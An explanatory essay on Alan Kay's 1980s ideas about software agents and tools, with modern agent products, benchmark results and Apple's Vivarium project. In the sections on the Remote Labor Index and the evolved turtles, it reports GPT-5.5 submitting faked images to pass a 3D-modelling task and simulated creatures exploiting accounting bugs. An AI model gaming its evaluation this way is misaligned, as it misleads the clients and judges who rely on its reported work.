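# Alan Kay's 1980s writing on software agents and user interfaces

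## What Kay meant by an agent, and how it differs from a tool

A software agent is a computer program that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps, carries them out, and asks for advice when it gets stuck. In 2026 the word mostly refers to products built on language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, but the idea is decades older. The American computer scientist Alan Kay described agents in a 1984 magazine article and again in a book chapter he wrote in 1989. He contrasted agents with tools, which a person operates directly while seeing the effect of each action immediately. Both texts are about the user interface, the software through which a person sees and directs what a computer does.

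Kay worked on tools before he turned to agents. After graduate work at the University of Utah, he formed the Learning Research Group in the early 1970s at Xerox PARC, the copier company's research centre in Palo Alto. The group contributed much to the overlapping windows, icons and menus that people still use. He then moved to the games company Atari (1981–84) and to Apple as a research fellow (1984–97). These dates come from Müller-Prove's *Alan Kay Media Center*, a catalogue of Kay's publications.

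Kay's article "Computer Software" appeared in *Scientific American* in September 1984. He wrote it to explain to lay readers what software is, and warned them not to look for the answer in the machinery: "To understand clay is not to understand the pot." He introduced agents as a guess about what might follow the spreadsheet. He wrote *User Interface: A Personal View* (1989) for designers. It was published as a chapter in *The Art of Human-Computer Interface Design* (1990), a collection edited by Brenda Laurel and conceived by S. Joy Mountford, manager of Apple's Human Interface Group. Kay began the chapter by asking whether user interface design was a real subject yet, and answered yes and no. He argued that the field had started when designers noticed that a better understanding of users' minds would change the whole way people work with computers.

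### The user illusion

Kay uses the term "user illusion" for the simplified story that a user builds to explain what a computer is doing and guess what it will do next. The phrase came out of Xerox PARC. Tognazzini, an interface designer, cites Kay for it but credits David Smith with coining it.

In a July 1990 interview for the television series *The Machine That Changed The World*, Kay said that a typical Macintosh executed about two million instructions a second, so if a window took one second to come to the front, the machine had executed two million instructions. In the user's story, a sheet of paper was underneath and is now on top. That story leaves out all those instructions and is false as an account of the machine, but it lets users predict what the next click will do, and most of them want nothing more from it.

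A designer can therefore improve an illusion by making it help users predict more accurately what the machine will do. The PARC rule was "what you see is what you get". In word processing, this means that the printed page will look like the page on the screen. In 1984 Kay used the phrase more broadly to mean that the picture on the screen should always match the user's idea of the machine's state, and that changing the picture should immediately change that state in a predictable way.

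The 1989 chapter gives a small example of the work involved. For a decade, text editors had separate "insert" and "replace" modes, and users had to remember which one was on. Kay and several others arrived at the same solution at about the same time, which was to allow a zero-width selection between two characters. Every edit then became a replacement. Typing replaces an empty selection with letters, and deleting replaces letters with an empty string.

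Kay also had a psychological reason for building illusions around the hand and the eye. The psychologist Jerome Bruner had repeated a well-known experiment in which a child watches water being poured from a squat glass into a tall thin one and says that the tall one holds more. Bruner hid the tall glass behind a card and asked again, and the child said the amounts must be the same. When he took the card away, the child switched back. Bruner concluded that the mind has several separate mentalities, among them ones for doing, images and symbols. Kay and his colleagues provided for all three, with the mouse for doing, icons and windows for images, and the programming language Smalltalk for symbols.

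In the interview, Kay called the symbolic part the least successful thing they did. This matters for agents because a request to an agent consists almost entirely of symbols and involves the hand and eye very little.

### Direct leverage, in three cells

Kay used the term "direct leverage" for the power a person gains by using the illusion as a tool, or as a kit for making things. His example was the spreadsheet, a grid of cells that each hold a number or a rule for computing one. VisiCalc, the program that brought spreadsheets to personal computers, ran on the weak 8-bit machines that Kay had a low opinion of. In *The Machine That Changed The World*, he said that people at PARC reacted with admiration and shock: "we couldn't believe that we hadn't seen it."

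What Kay valued in a spreadsheet was how rarely it surprises anyone. Only a cell's own rule can change what the cell shows. Take an order for chairs:

| Cell | Contents | At first | After the price rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, price of one chair | a typed number | 40 | 50 |
| A2, number of chairs | a typed number | 30 | 30 |
| A3, total | A1 × A2 | 1,200 | 1,500 |

When someone changes the 40 in A1 to 50, the total goes from 1,200 to 1,500 as they watch. If the total seems wrong, they have two cells to check. If they type 500 by mistake, the total immediately becomes 15,000, and they can fix it by typing 50 again.

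Now suppose that the budget is still 1,200, and the person asks a program to furnish the room within it. No cell holds a rule for this. The program could cut the order to 24 chairs, since 24 × 50 is 1,200. It could look for a supplier who still charges 40, or come back and ask whether six people would mind standing. Kay's term for what the person gains here is indirect leverage, the power that comes from having an agent pursue one's purposes. It has a price. The figure in A2 may now change for a reason that appears nowhere in the grid, and the guarantee that made the spreadsheet so easy to follow no longer holds. (Spreadsheet programs have long had a goal-seeking command that comes close to this, but there the person names the cell to vary and the program only does the arithmetic.)

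Tools and agents also differ in what the user starts with. In the interfaces that Kay helped design, the user selects an object on the screen and then chooses what to do with it from a menu. With an agent, the user starts with a goal, and the program has to find the right objects.

### The soft robot

In the 1984 article, Kay traced the idea of an agent to John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, in the mid-1950s. He credited the word "agent" to Oliver Selfridge, a few years later, when both men were at MIT. According to Kay, they had in mind a system that would take a goal, carry out the details, and ask for advice in human terms when it got stuck. He called such a program a "soft robot", meaning a robot made of software that works inside the computer.

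Kay told the story again on the first day of the 1990 interview, transcribed as *Alan Kay interviewed for the TV series* (1990). In this version, McCarthy expected computers to join up into huge information utilities, modeled on the power company, that would supply all of human knowledge. People would need an intelligent agent to help them find anything in these utilities. The agent would perhaps not be as smart as its user, but it would be expert at finding things. McCarthy called it the "advice taker" because the user would have to give it advice. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied hand-written rules from human specialists, mostly gave advice to their users instead.

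Kay may have merged two of McCarthy's interests here. McCarthy's paper on the advice taker, "Programs with Common Sense", describes a program that accepts statements in formal logic and deduces what to do. Its worked example is getting from a desk to the airport, which doesn't involve a network.

Kay's own reason for wanting agents, however, was the network. In 1990 he said that the Macintosh's techniques do not work well for someone connected to a trillion objects scattered all over the world. At one second per object, a person would need about 32,000 years to look at them all, so something else has to do the looking, day and night. This is the job of the librarian and the "go-fer" he had sketched in 1984.

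### Manipulating a tool and managing an agent

By 1989 Kay was distinguishing the two by saying that people manipulate tools and manage agents. The chapter's longer passage on this is missing from a later reprint, and this account relies on the paraphrase in Parry's post *Manipulation versus management, tools versus agents*. In that paraphrase, people have always extended themselves both by working physical things directly and by convincing others to work toward their goals. They want to know how efficiently they can handle a tool, and whether they can trust an agent to finish the job.

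Kay also drew this distinction himself in *The Machine That Changed The World*. He called tools extensions of gesture, and included not only levers and wheels but also language and mathematics, which let people handle difficult things as if by hand. To explain agents, he cited the historian Lewis Mumford, who held that most of the machinery humans ever made had other humans as its moving parts. People build cities and cultures by getting one another to take on goals, and anyone who takes on a person's goal and acts on that person's behalf is an agent. Kay's test for telling the two apart was that a person watches a tool while manipulating it, whereas an agent watches the person.

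Kay wrote in 1989 that tools have always been romantic, from swords to musical instruments to personal computers. He acknowledged that managing complex processes has less cachet than a hero with a sword, but he thought its real romance was "nothing less than the creation of civilization itself".

An agent in Kay's sense does not need much intelligence. His non-human examples were a sheepdog, perhaps a horse, and a thermostat, which takes on the goal of keeping a room at some temperature and works toward it while nobody is around. Asked whether an agent must have artificial intelligence, he offered "flexible competence" as a less loaded name. Including the thermostat stretches the idea a good deal, since a thermostat cannot ask for advice and so does not meet the 1984 description.

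An agent also doesn't need a face. In *Designing Agents as if People Mattered*, Thomas Erickson of Apple separates what a program does from how the screen portrays it, since people use "agent" for both. Kay's definitions concern what the program does. Erickson describes an energy management system at Apple, much like Kay's thermostat, that turned the lights off outside working hours. One Saturday evening a six-year-old girl asked who had turned them off, and her father told her the computer had. After somebody switched the lights back on, she told him to make the computer turn them off again. He said it would in a few minutes. The girl thought the computer was a tool her father could operate, but it followed a schedule neither of them had set, to serve somebody else's goal.

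The 1989 chapter lists what people communicate with: themselves, their tools, their colleagues and other people, and finally their agents. Kay wrote that personal computing had so far concentrated on the first two, and he wanted it to grow into a "grand collaboration" that included the rest. The chapter also gives his shortest definition of agents, as computer processes that act as guide, coach and amanuensis (a secretary who takes dictation). These roles are surprisingly modest compared with the soft robot, since none of them involves going off with a goal and coming back with a result. A guide or coach leaves the work to the person, and a secretary taking dictation writes down what someone else has already thought out.

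The definition was also easy to meet. Vellum, a technical drawing program, has a Drafting Assistant that helps the user hit an exact point, such as the middle of a line. Vellum's maker did not call the assistant an agent, but a 1992 *Programming Paradigms* column reports that Tognazzini did, because it fitted Kay's phrase. By the 1984 description, it looks more like a very good tool, since the user is drawing the whole time and sees each effect at once.

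Kay's next definition, in a 1991 *Scientific American* article that Müller-Prove excerpts, went much further. It describes agents that take on their owner's goals, confer with the owner about strategy, and use reasoning to "fabricate goals of their own". Over seven years, Kay used the word for anything from a thermostat to a program that sets itself new aims. His 1984 definition lies between the two and best fits what people mean by an agent in 2026.

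Chip Huyen's *Agents* (2025) describes agents built on large general-purpose AI models as "assistants, coworkers, and coaches". The coach was also on Kay's list, and the coworker is closer to the soft robot than to the amanuensis. But the meaning of "tool" has changed. Huyen says that tools and planning determine an agent's capabilities, and these tools are things the agent operates, which may well include a spreadsheet.

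## The jobs Kay gave to agents, and who does them now

All the jobs Kay gave agents in his 1984 article involve finding things. By then a home computer with a modem could reach hundreds of databases over the telephone line, but each had its own commands, which the user had to learn first. *Designing a Desktop Information System*, by Apple researchers who studied how people look things up, describes the same obstacle.

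### The librarian

Kay put the limit of browsing at about 5,000 entries. Looking through that many at one second each takes 83 minutes, so even a determined person probably wouldn't do it twice. For a larger collection, the user needs an agent that acts as a librarian. The user gives it a subject or a question, and it searches the collection and returns a short selection.

People could have used this help even with their own files. Scott McGregor and his team at Hewlett-Packard logged the commands people typed on Unix computers. Between 25 and 66 percent of each person's commands only moved around the file system and searched it for related files. McGregor published the figure in a 1991 article, which UnixWorld's *Smarter Programming Brings Smarter Computers* (1992) then discussed.

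The closest counterpart to Kay's librarian today is the research agent, such as OpenAI's deep research, released in February 2025. The user types a question, and the agent often asks a follow-up question to narrow it down. It then searches the web and reads for several minutes, sometimes half an hour, before returning a report with citations. The request and the search match Kay's librarian well, but the user gets an essay about the sources instead of the sources themselves. Readers who want to judge the selection have to work backwards from the citations, which don't show what the agent read and left out.

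Selection was also the job that people in the 1980s expected to be difficult. The writer Stewart Brand spent time at MIT's Media Lab, a research centre for new media. In his 1987 book about it, *The Media Lab*, he wrote that a computer could find out which subjects a person cared about, but would have "a hell of a time" detecting which items that person would consider good. He suggested having the program consult people whose taste the user shares. For his own movie-search program, he would have named two newspaper critics.

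### The pilot and the single system

The pilot gets a question whose answer is spread over several databases. It queries each one in turn, using that database's commands, and brings back what it finds. The user no longer has to learn the commands but still sees a collection of separate systems.

Kay thought it would be better still if an agent presented all the systems to the user as one, but he called this a remarkably hard problem. Suppose someone wants everything written about office chairs since 1980 and has two archives to search. One files articles by the day they appeared, and the other by the day a clerk typed them in. One has a field for the author, while the other has a byline that sometimes names a news agency. A pilot only has to know how to query both archives, but an agent that merges them also has to decide which fields mean the same thing and how to handle those that only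 nearly match.

Kay still wanted the single system in 1989. He wrote that people would feel the network without seeing it at all, and that they would feel it as a change in capacity and range from what they were used to on their own hard disk.

Today much of the pilot's work runs through shared standards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published one, the Model Context Protocol, in November 2024. A service's operator writes a small program that lists the operations the service offers, describes each in ordinary words and specifies the inputs it needs. An agent reads the list, picks an operation, sends a request in the standard form and gets the result. Connecting 10 agent products to 20 services could take 200 connectors without a standard, one for each pair, but a shared standard reduces that to 30, one for each product and each service.

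That mostly covers the job of pilot. The single system exists only in part, because the protocol specifies the form of a request but leaves the model to interpret the data. A language model can usually guess that a byline is an author. If it guesses wrong, the user sees a single answer with no sign that two archives differed.

### The go-fer and the personal newspaper

The last job Kay gave to agents was for a persistent "go-fer" that searches 24 hours a day for things that match its user's interests and presents them as a personal magazine. The other agents start when somebody asks a question, but the go-fer has only a standing profile of those interests and has to decide by itself when something is worth reporting.

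It had a working precedent at MIT. Fen Labalme, then an undergraduate, created NewsPeek in 1980–81 at the Architecture Machine Group, the Media Lab's forerunner. The group had just received a terminal for Nexis, a huge commercial news database with a clunky interface. In openprivacy's *NewsPeek*, Labalme recalls adding saved searches and a way to share preferences. Labalme left the finished thesis in an adviser's office in August 1981, went to California for a job meant to last six to nine months, and stayed. MIT's record therefore dates the thesis, *The design and implementation of NewsPeek* by Labalme (2018), 37 years after Labalme finished it.

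By the time Brand saw it, NewsPeek drew every day on Nexis, Dow Jones, the wire services and television news. Walter Bender, who ran the lab's electronic publishing, slid a finger across the screen to move the text and touched a lead paragraph to open the story. Old clippings appeared in pale yellow, like aging newsprint. When he touched an item about an oil refinery explosion, the picture turned into a clip NewsPeek had captured from the evening news. A companion program, NewsPrint, printed the captions of ABC's evening news every night with pictures taken from the broadcast. It captured each picture about a third of the way through the item, because the format of the news was predictable.

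Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's co-founder, insisted that the summary of the reader's own mail was the most important thing on NewsPeek's front page. He told an audience at Shell that if Gadhafi had invaded the United States the same night their meeting fell through, his top headline would have been about the meeting.

It is less clear how well NewsPeek knew its readers. McGregor listed it among the few systems that learned a user's preferences from earlier sessions. But Brand reports that Bender and Negroponte were frustrated that they could not fit the demonstration to each visitor. Negroponte also complained that he had never seen an expert system that pretended to be an expert on its user. His wife filled that role for him by reading the newspapers and telling him what he needed to know. Labalme's saved searches sound more modest than either account, since a reader states an interest once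 and the program keeps looking. None of them describes NewsPeek asking for advice, so it seems to have done much of the go-fer's job without being much of an agent by the 1984 definition.

The magazine format mattered too. Negroponte arranged to receive the *Wall Street Journal*'s news summary electronically while he was in Greece, and got it before American readers did. But he didn't use it, preferring to wait two days for the paper edition because its typefaces and layout made it easy to scan.

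MIT continued the idea with Fishwrap, a personal newspaper that came out of a freshman seminar Bender co-led in the autumn of 1992. Its developers planned to try advertising, such as, in MIT News's example, a record-store coupon for a dollar off a CD by the reader's favourite artist. A go-fer that picks coupons serves the shop as well as the reader. In a passage collected by Elon University, Negroponte was by 1995 imagining an agent that would read every newspaper and news wire and catch every broadcast on the planet, then make a summary "printed in an edition of one".

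Several products now do this. OpenAI's Pulse, introduced in September 2025, does research overnight using a person's past chats and, with permission, their calendar and email. In the morning it delivers short illustrated cards. This is very close to Kay's magazine, and access to the calendar and email might let it put Negroponte's cancelled meeting on the front page. A smaller example is assafelovic's *GPT Newspaper*, an open-source program that splits the work among six agents. One searches the web for news, another selects stories to suit the reader's interests, and the rest help write, edit and lay out the paper. Unlike NewsPeek, which delivered stories written by journalists, these programs write the text themselves, so the reader depends on them for the wording as well as the choice of stories.

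Persistence is harder to judge from a product announcement. On Product Hunt, a site where developers present new software, one user of ChatGPT's scheduled tasks complained that for a few weeks they could edit old tasks but not add new ones, and said they wanted "a tool that didn't change the rules all the time". This is only one complaint, but a tool that can't accept new tasks for weeks falls short of a go-fer that searches day and night.

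### Goals of their own

In his 1991 article "Computers, Networks and Education", Kay asked for agents that would not only find information but also make up goals of their own. This could mean that an agent works out what else its owner must want, given what the owner has already asked for. In an example Negroponte gave in the 1980s, his travel-planning program would pass his flight schedule to his newspaper program, which would then print the weather at Heathrow without a request from him. Kay could also have meant that an agent might adopt aims its owner never had and might not share. The milder reading seems likelier, because Kay's agent reasons its way to new goals and consults its owner along the way, but his wording allows both.

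In the milder sense, agents now routinely make up goals. A research agent given one broad question breaks it into smaller ones and pursues each, and most users never look at the list. McGregor was more cautious with MindShare, a prototype he and two colleagues built at Hewlett-Packard in 1989 to predict which files a person would need next. They let it act on a guess only when a wrong guess would do no damage, for example by fetching a file early or reordering a menu.

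### Paid work, and the job Kay left out

None of the agents on Kay's 1984 list makes anything. The biggest omission is writing software, now one of the main uses of agents. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's engineers used Claude Fable 5.2 before its release for software migrations (moving a program onto new foundations) that would otherwise have been infeasible.

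Kay's ideas about programming may explain the gap. In the 1989 chapter he recalled believing, in the 1960s, that a computer could not truly belong to its users until they could program it. He then visited a school where children were writing LOGO programs that generated poetry and translated English into Pig Latin. Kay compared this to literacy, the ability both to use what others have made in a medium (reading) and to make things for others (writing). Someone who thinks of programming as a kind of writing has little reason to give the job to an agent.

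*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests how well agents do paid work, using real freelance projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. They include 3D modelling, architecture, animation, audio production and web applications. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human judges compare it with the professional's version, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good.

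| Results published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Early press reports gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1 percent, but that covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If it had failed all of the remaining 22 projects, its rate would still have been 14.6 percent. The testers also let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for the other two models, and they improved the software around all three, so the rise since 2025 is not due to the models alone.

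The last row is Anthropic's figure for Fable 5.2 at high effort, which is about 99 of the 240 projects. The best agent a year earlier completed six.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks done by staff at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre.

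These tasks come from a single organisation, and matching a good employee is harder than delivering acceptable freelance work. How the models failed matters more for Kay's list. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also chose their own output over better work by people. Brand had expected something like this in 1987, when he wrote that computers would find the right subjects more easily than good material.

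### Asking for advice when stuck

Kay's 1984 agent asks for advice when it gets stuck, whereas deep research asks its questions at the start. Asking early helps when the request is vague, but many choices only come up along the way. For example, a program furnishing a room on a fixed budget only discovers that it must choose between fewer chairs and a cheaper supplier when it gets the new price.

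Anthropic (2026) measured how much autonomy people gave Claude in November 2025 by having Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts. The measure doesn't show how often an agent stops to ask, since one with a lot of autonomy might still do so often, or never. When to interrupt someone is a human-design issue. Pattie Maes, a Media Lab professor who was already giving interviews about agents in 1995, told Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?* that the people who build agents optimize them as engineering and "not at all" for human-design issues.

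Agents have little reason to ask questions on the Remote Labor Index, since the judges score only the finished work. In the July tests, a second program gave the advice. This critic opened the files, took screenshots, checked them against the brief as a demanding client would, and sent the work back for changes until the work passed or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety thinks this loop turned extra spending into better work.

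A critic of this kind has limits, because judging the work can be as hard as doing it. 新智元 reports that when the Center tried automated judges in place of people, the automated judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. On one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of the object, and a judge could catch this only by opening the model file and inspecting its geometry. The kind of agent Kay described would have asked the client a question instead.

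## How Kay thought agents might be built, and the Vivarium project

In 1984 no program could do the jobs Kay had in mind for agents. A common objection was that none ever would, because computers can do only what people program them to do. Kay answered this objection in "Computer Software" with an argument drawn from biology.

### From atoms to cats

Kay argued that it must be possible to make a mind out of simple parts, because people think and are made of atoms, which don't. The simplicity of a computer's parts therefore doesn't by itself rule out an intelligent program. A computer does only what it is programmed to do, but Kay pointed out that the same is true of a fertilized egg, which follows the chemistry it starts with and still grows into someone who can read.

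The argument works only if a mind depends on how its parts fit together, not on what they are made of. The philosopher John Searle had denied this in 1980, arguing that simulating a mind doesn't create one, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The dispute matters little for agents, because a simulated librarian does its job if it finds a real article.

Kay thought the hard part of building a mind was finding the architecture, the arrangement of simple parts that makes the whole intelligent, and the egg doesn't reveal how to do that. He looked for clues in the range of animal behaviour. Some animals act almost entirely on behaviour they are born with. Others learn much of what they do through play and culture, and his example was the cat and its mice. In 1930, the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had shown how much a cat has to learn. Of 21 kittens that grew up watching their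 mothers kill rats, 18 became rat killers, compared with only 3 of 18 that grew up with a rat for company.

Kay complained that AI had copied only the hard-wired kind of behaviour, in expert systems whose hand-written rules did not improve with use. McCarthy's "Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense", published the same year, gave an example from MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics. MYCIN would prescribe two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera bacteria in the gut. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die long before the treatment ended.

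Kay then named three developments that he thought very unlikely in the near future, though not impossible. He did not expect anyone to build an adult mind directly, or to build an infant's mind and raise it to adulthood. He also doubted that existing AI techniques held the seeds of a program that could really learn.

### The Vivarium

Three years later Kay told a group of technologists in Los Angeles that AI had so far produced only the equivalent of a termite, and that nothing came close to what a fish can do, "let alone a cat". *Pied Piper of the Computer* (1987), a magazine profile of Kay, describes the talk. He showed a video of animated sharks searching for food. Making it had taken the equivalent of a dozen supercomputers, and a person still had to program what the sharks did. Kay wanted a child with one personal computer to be able to make animals that acted on their own.

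That was the aim of the Vivarium, the research project that Kay and Ann Marion started at Apple. A vivarium is an enclosure for keeping animals in something like their natural surroundings, but in this one both the animals and the surroundings were simulated. According to *Tracing the Dynabook* (Maxwell, 2006), a history of Kay's educational work, the idea came from the master's thesis Marion wrote while working with Kay's team at Atari. She had proposed a game with semi-autonomous cartoon characters, and settled on fish that eat one another.

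John Sculley, Apple's chief executive, approved the project by the end of 1985, and Marion ran it with a staff of eight. Its advisers included Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, and Jim Henson, who created the Muppets. At one point the team was working on a computer interface for Koko, the gorilla famous for using sign language.

Kay chose the Open School, a public elementary school in Los Angeles, because it already taught through projects and exploration. He wanted to work with a single class, but the principal, Bobby Blatt, insisted on including the whole school, as she recalls in *Points of View* (edited by Piumarta and Rose, 2010), a book of tributes to Kay. Apple supplied one computer for every two children. The teachers disliked having a classroom that looked like a factory, so they and Kay designed a desk with the computer sunk under a clear plastic top. According to Maxwell, Apple also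 spent about $100,000 a year on art, music and other activities not directly related to computers. Maxwell dates the launch to January 1986, although Blatt remembers the school joining in 1985.

The fish were supposed to become the network agents that Kay thought everyone would need within a decade or so. Two of the advisers, Stewart Brand and the publisher Richard Wurman, were building a database that looked like an underwater cave. A child's fish would swim into the cave, gather information and bring it back. If all went to plan, the fish would be running these errands in two years. Kay told the profile's writer that if a child's fish put together a composition, the teachers would give it an A.

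### How to program a fish

The children programmed mainly in Playground, a language Fenton and Beck (1989) describe in *Playground*. A child drew an object on the screen and attached named rules to it. Each rule had an action, such as removing some food, and could also have a condition, such as the object being over the food. All the rules ran at the same time, and any rule could excite another (switch it on) or inhibit it (hold it back).

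Michael Travers built a similar system for the project at MIT and described it in *Agar* (Travers, 1989). Apple funded the work, and Minsky supervised him. In both systems, these small parts are called "agents", after Minsky's theory that a mind is a society of simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. An agent in Kay's sense is the whole animal, so "rule" is the clearer word for the parts.

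Fenton and Beck print one set of rules for a predator and another for its prey. A fish that both eats and avoids being eaten needs some of each:

| Rule | What it does |
|---|---|
| Wander | Picks a new random direction every two seconds |
| Hunger | Adds 1 to the fish's hunger on every cycle; above 10, excites Go to food |
| Go to food | Points the fish at the nearest food |
| Eat | When the fish is over food, removes the food and resets hunger to 0 |
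| Flee | When a shark is near, inhibits Wander, points the fish directly away from the shark and moves it 6 steps |

(The condition in Flee is an addition. The printed rule has none, so the prey would flee all the time.)

Suppose the fish is facing north with its hunger at 12, and there is food due east. The "Go to food" rule turns it right by 90 degrees, and it swims over and eats. If there is also a shark due east, a little beyond the food, "Go to food" still points the fish east, while "Flee" points it west. Each rule is sensible, but both set the fish's heading, so the result may depend on which ran last.

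Kay compared Playground to a spreadsheet. In a 2001 message, which Kahn quotes in *Squeak-dev digest, Vol 1 #216* (2001), he described its objects as something like "a collection of generalized spreadsheet cells", all running at once. Unlike a spreadsheet cell, which has only one rule, the fish's heading has at least three.

One remedy is to have Flee inhibit Go to food, just as it already inhibits Wander. The fish is then safe from the shark, but it starves if the shark stays. Travers's system offered finer control. When several rules send a request to the same motor on the same cycle, the programmer can choose how to combine them:

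- **Take the first request.** The fish goes east or west depending on the order in which the rules ran.
- **Add the requests.** A right turn of 90 degrees and a left turn of 90 degrees make zero, so the fish carries on north, still hungry and with the shark still nearby.
- **Take the request with the highest priority.** If hunger sets the priority of eating and a nearby shark gives fleeing a priority of 20, the fish flees when its hunger is 12 and goes for the food when it reaches 21.

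The last method gives the most lifelike fish, but somebody has to choose the 20. If the number is too high, the fish starves, and if it is too low, the shark eats it. No number resolves this permanently, because an animal's drives are always partly in conflict, as Travers wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Programming with Agents* (Travers, 1996), for which Kay was a reader.

With enough rules, the animals could do things that no single rule describes. Travers's most complex example was a colony of ants, with about 40 rules per ant. An ant that finds food carries it home and marks the ground with a scent. Other ants that cross the scent follow it to the food and mark the trail again on their way back. When the food runs out, the ants stop renewing the scent and the trail evaporates. The ants coordinate in this way even though each one senses mostly what is near it. The exception is a sensor Travers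 gave each ant that always indicated the way home. The colony was good evidence for Kay's claim about simple parts, though only at the level of insect behavior.

### What the children made of it

Fenton and Beck tested Playground in the spring of 1989 with 60 pupils in the fourth and fifth grades. The children came in two groups of 30, twice a week for four weeks. Each one-hour session began with a demonstration, and then the children worked in pairs. They learned to move an object, then to make a fish that looked for food when it was hungry, then to add plankton and plants that grew, reproduced and died. A teachers' strike ended the test before the next lesson, which would have introduced a shark and had the fish weigh hunger against fear.

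About three weeks later the researchers questioned the children, who remembered a good deal. Most had managed the tasks and enjoyed them. They also complained about bugs, slowness, unhelpful error messages and awkward syntax. The version they used lacked the English-like wording that came later. One child had built an aquarium with a whale, jellyfish, rays, crabs and two species of plankton, using features that neither the teacher nor the workbook had explained. The children asked for improvements such as speech recognition and "clairvoyant typing".

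These are the developers' own impressions, without a comparison group, but they suggest that ten-year-olds can write rules for a simple animal. Maxwell writes, however, that complex behaviour proved difficult to program in Playground, and that the teachers and children took more easily to HyperCard, Apple's program for linking cards of text and pictures. At one stage the school's Macintoshes needed an extra circuit board to run Playground at a tolerable speed.

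The most serious gap for anyone hoping to build an agent was in handling sequences. Travers wrote in 1996 that neither his own system nor Playground had any real support for doing one thing after another, "which led to some frustration". A fish can manage without such support by responding to whatever is nearby, but a program that furnishes a room on a budget has to find the prices, compare them, and then place the order, keeping track of which steps it has done.

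Neither Maxwell's history nor Blatt's chapter describes a fish that ran errands or put together a composition. The project lost momentum, and by about 1993 Apple, then in financial trouble, had pulled out of the school. Maxwell found little effect on Apple's products. When the school questioned former pupils in 1994, some spoke warmly of their time there. One sixteen-year-old said the project had led him to choose computer classes, and a fourteen-year-old credited the Apple-funded music lessons with producing "an excellent clarinet player". Blatt chose these comments for a birthday tribute. They are about schooling, and none mentions an animal that acted on its own.

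Kay might not have counted all this as failure, since he told the profile's writer that a good researcher will give "directions, but not goals". But the two-year plan for the fish was a goal, and the project missed it.

### Learning, and turtles that cheated

The Vivarium's animals had mostly hand-written behaviour, so Kay's criticism of expert systems applied to them too. Travers knew this, and his thesis imagines a 1998 classroom where a girl called Irene teaches a simulated raccoon called Roger to wash his food. She writes the rules and leaves him running overnight. By morning, Roger may have improved or invented a new way of washing.

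The thesis suggests that one way an animal like Roger might learn is by recording what happens to it as a branching sequence of events. The animal could then replay the record with its muscles switched off, see where a branch leads and avoid the bad ones. Travers used this idea to explain why a chimpanzee walked past buried grapefruit without a glance, then came back to dig it up while the others dozed. On this account, the chimpanzee needed only a memory of losing food to stronger apes, and no theory of what other apes know. Travers did not build this mechanism, and wrote that the flexibility of mammals was "far from solved".

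Travers got some simulated turtles to improve by evolution. Each turtle had a grid of numbers that determined how it moved in response to what it sensed. Turtles that ate enough could reproduce, and each offspring inherited the grid with a small random change. Over many generations the turtles got better at catching prey, though no one had written a rule for how to do it.

The turtles also got better at exploiting mistakes in the simulation. Movement was supposed to use energy in proportion to the distance travelled, but the program counted backward movement as a negative distance. One strain evolved to swim backwards and gained energy with every step. Another exploited an error in the accounting for births, so that each parent died at once and left its offspring more energy than the parent had ever had. These turtles multiplied so fast during an overnight run that they filled the computer's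 memory and crashed it. Language models also exploit mistakes like these, as with GPT-5.5's faked pictures.

### Knowledge Navigator

While children in the Vivarium project worked on fish, Apple made *Knowledge Navigator* (1987), a video imagining a fully working agent. It follows a Berkeley professor in about 2009 whose agent appears on a computer screen as a man in a bow tie. The agent looks up research, handles calls and helps the professor compare the clearing of the Amazon rainforest with the spread of the Sahara.

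In Piumarta and Rose's book, Sculley writes that the concept came out of a year he and Kay spent working out what might seem obvious in twenty years. Kay was sure it wasn't far-fetched, but nobody could build it yet, so they simulated the experience with film. Kay's wife, the screenwriter Bonnie MacBird, worked on the video with Hugh Dubberly and Doris Mitch of Apple's creative team. Kay and Sculley then took it around the world and got it onto Soviet television. Sculley credits Kay with jointly developing the idea rather than making the film. He may be generous with the credit, since he was writing more than twenty years later in a book honouring Kay.

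Apple never meant the Navigator to be a product, and Apple's engineers argued about it. Stanford's engineering school debated whether computing should move toward human-like agents or toward something like the powered suit that Sigourney Weaver wears in *Aliens*, which was Kay's distinction between agents and tools.

Sculley's son, a scientist at Berkeley, read a draft of the chapter and told his father that the predictions had come true almost to the day. In 2009 he had used a NASA program called Giovanni to get satellite data. He drew a box on a map, clicked on start and end dates, and had a chart in about five seconds. He calls Giovanni an agent, but it was a very good tool rather than an agent, because he chose the region, dates and data himself and worked out what the chart meant.

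### The three forecasts and language models

A language model gets its knowledge from training, not from people writing it by hand. The model starts as a network of random numbers. It predicts the next word in a piece of text, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every number slightly to reduce it. This is repeated over trillions of words. Further training then rewards the model for good answers and completed tasks. In a way this is closer to Travers's turtles than to the fish, because the turtles' behaviour was also in a grid of numbers that improved in small steps. However, the turtles depended on random changes, while modern training calculates which way to move each number.

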